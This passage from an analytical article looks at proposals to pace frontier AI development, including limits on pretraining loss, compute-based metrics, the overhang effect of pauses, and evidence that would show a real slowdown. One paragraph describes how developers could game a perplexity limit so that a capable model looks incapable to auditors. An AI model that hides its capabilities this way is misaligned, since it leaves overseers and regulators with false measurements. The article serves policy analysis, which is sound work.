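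So by its own measure, OpenAI was speeding up in the year its leaders endorsed pacing. The size of the change is less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts Ord is right but considers it possible.

Loss also misses much of the improvement in AI models. Mowshowitz points out that it barely differs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later. Most of the improvement between them came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If developers had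 agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's level, as measured by loss, OpenAI could have stayed close to the limit until late 2025 while its products improved greatly.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures on 4 December and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but listed drawbacks to limiting loss. A limit would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the wait to find better training methods. Limiting computing power would have this second drawback too, because better methods, Kaplan writes, have contributed most to recent progress.

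Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could cheat. A very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, so it would look incapable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for developers to build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. They still favour a limit on loss as a first standard that developers could improve.

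Their most serious concern is overhang, the progress that builds up unused during a pause. Suppose AI normally improves by one point a month. Developers stop training stronger models for six months but keep finding better methods at the usual rate, then need one month to train a model that uses them all. That model is seven points better, so AI still reaches ten points in month ten, as it would have without the pause. If the pause also halves the rate at which developers find methods, the model is only 3.5 points better and AI reaches ten points 3.5 months late. A pause therefore has a lasting effect only if it slows research as well as training. Even a temporary delay gives safety researchers more time, though they may then face a sudden jump.

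### What would count as a slowdown

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that computing power is among the easiest of these to verify. A company that moved a third of its computers from building stronger models to safety research would be making a real sacrifice. But all three metrics measure what goes into AI or how people supervise it, and a slowdown has to show up in what models can do.

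The most convincing sign of a slowdown would be a year or so of slower growth in the best results any company's models achieve on a broad range of tests. The tests would have to include unreleased models that companies use internally, because a pause in releases could otherwise look like a pause in progress. Growth on Epoch AI's index would have to fall by about 47% just to undo the acceleration of April 2024. The fall in OpenAI's loss would have to slow by about 86% to return to its rate before February 2026.

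Anthropic's six-week delay is too short to detect this way. The 13 models in OpenAI's data came out about four months apart on average, so a gap six weeks longer than usual could easily be chance. Test scores can also falsely suggest a slowdown, because they level off once models can solve nearly every problem in a test, even if the models are still improving. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

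A real slowdown could also have a cause other than pacing. After this autumn's fall in AI shares, developers might build weaker models than planned because they can't raise the money. To attribute a slowdown to pacing, someone would have to show that a company had the computers, methods and money for a stronger model and chose to wait. Embedded evaluators are well placed to show this if the company lets them publish what they see.

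No such evidence exists for the industry as a whole. Anthropic's next test comes in January, when it must decide whether the new model's safety and security are good enough to begin pretraining. It has said it may extend the delay if they aren't. If a rival released a much stronger model in the meantime and Anthropic still waited, that would be better evidence of restraint than the first six weeks, because it would have much more to lose by waiting.
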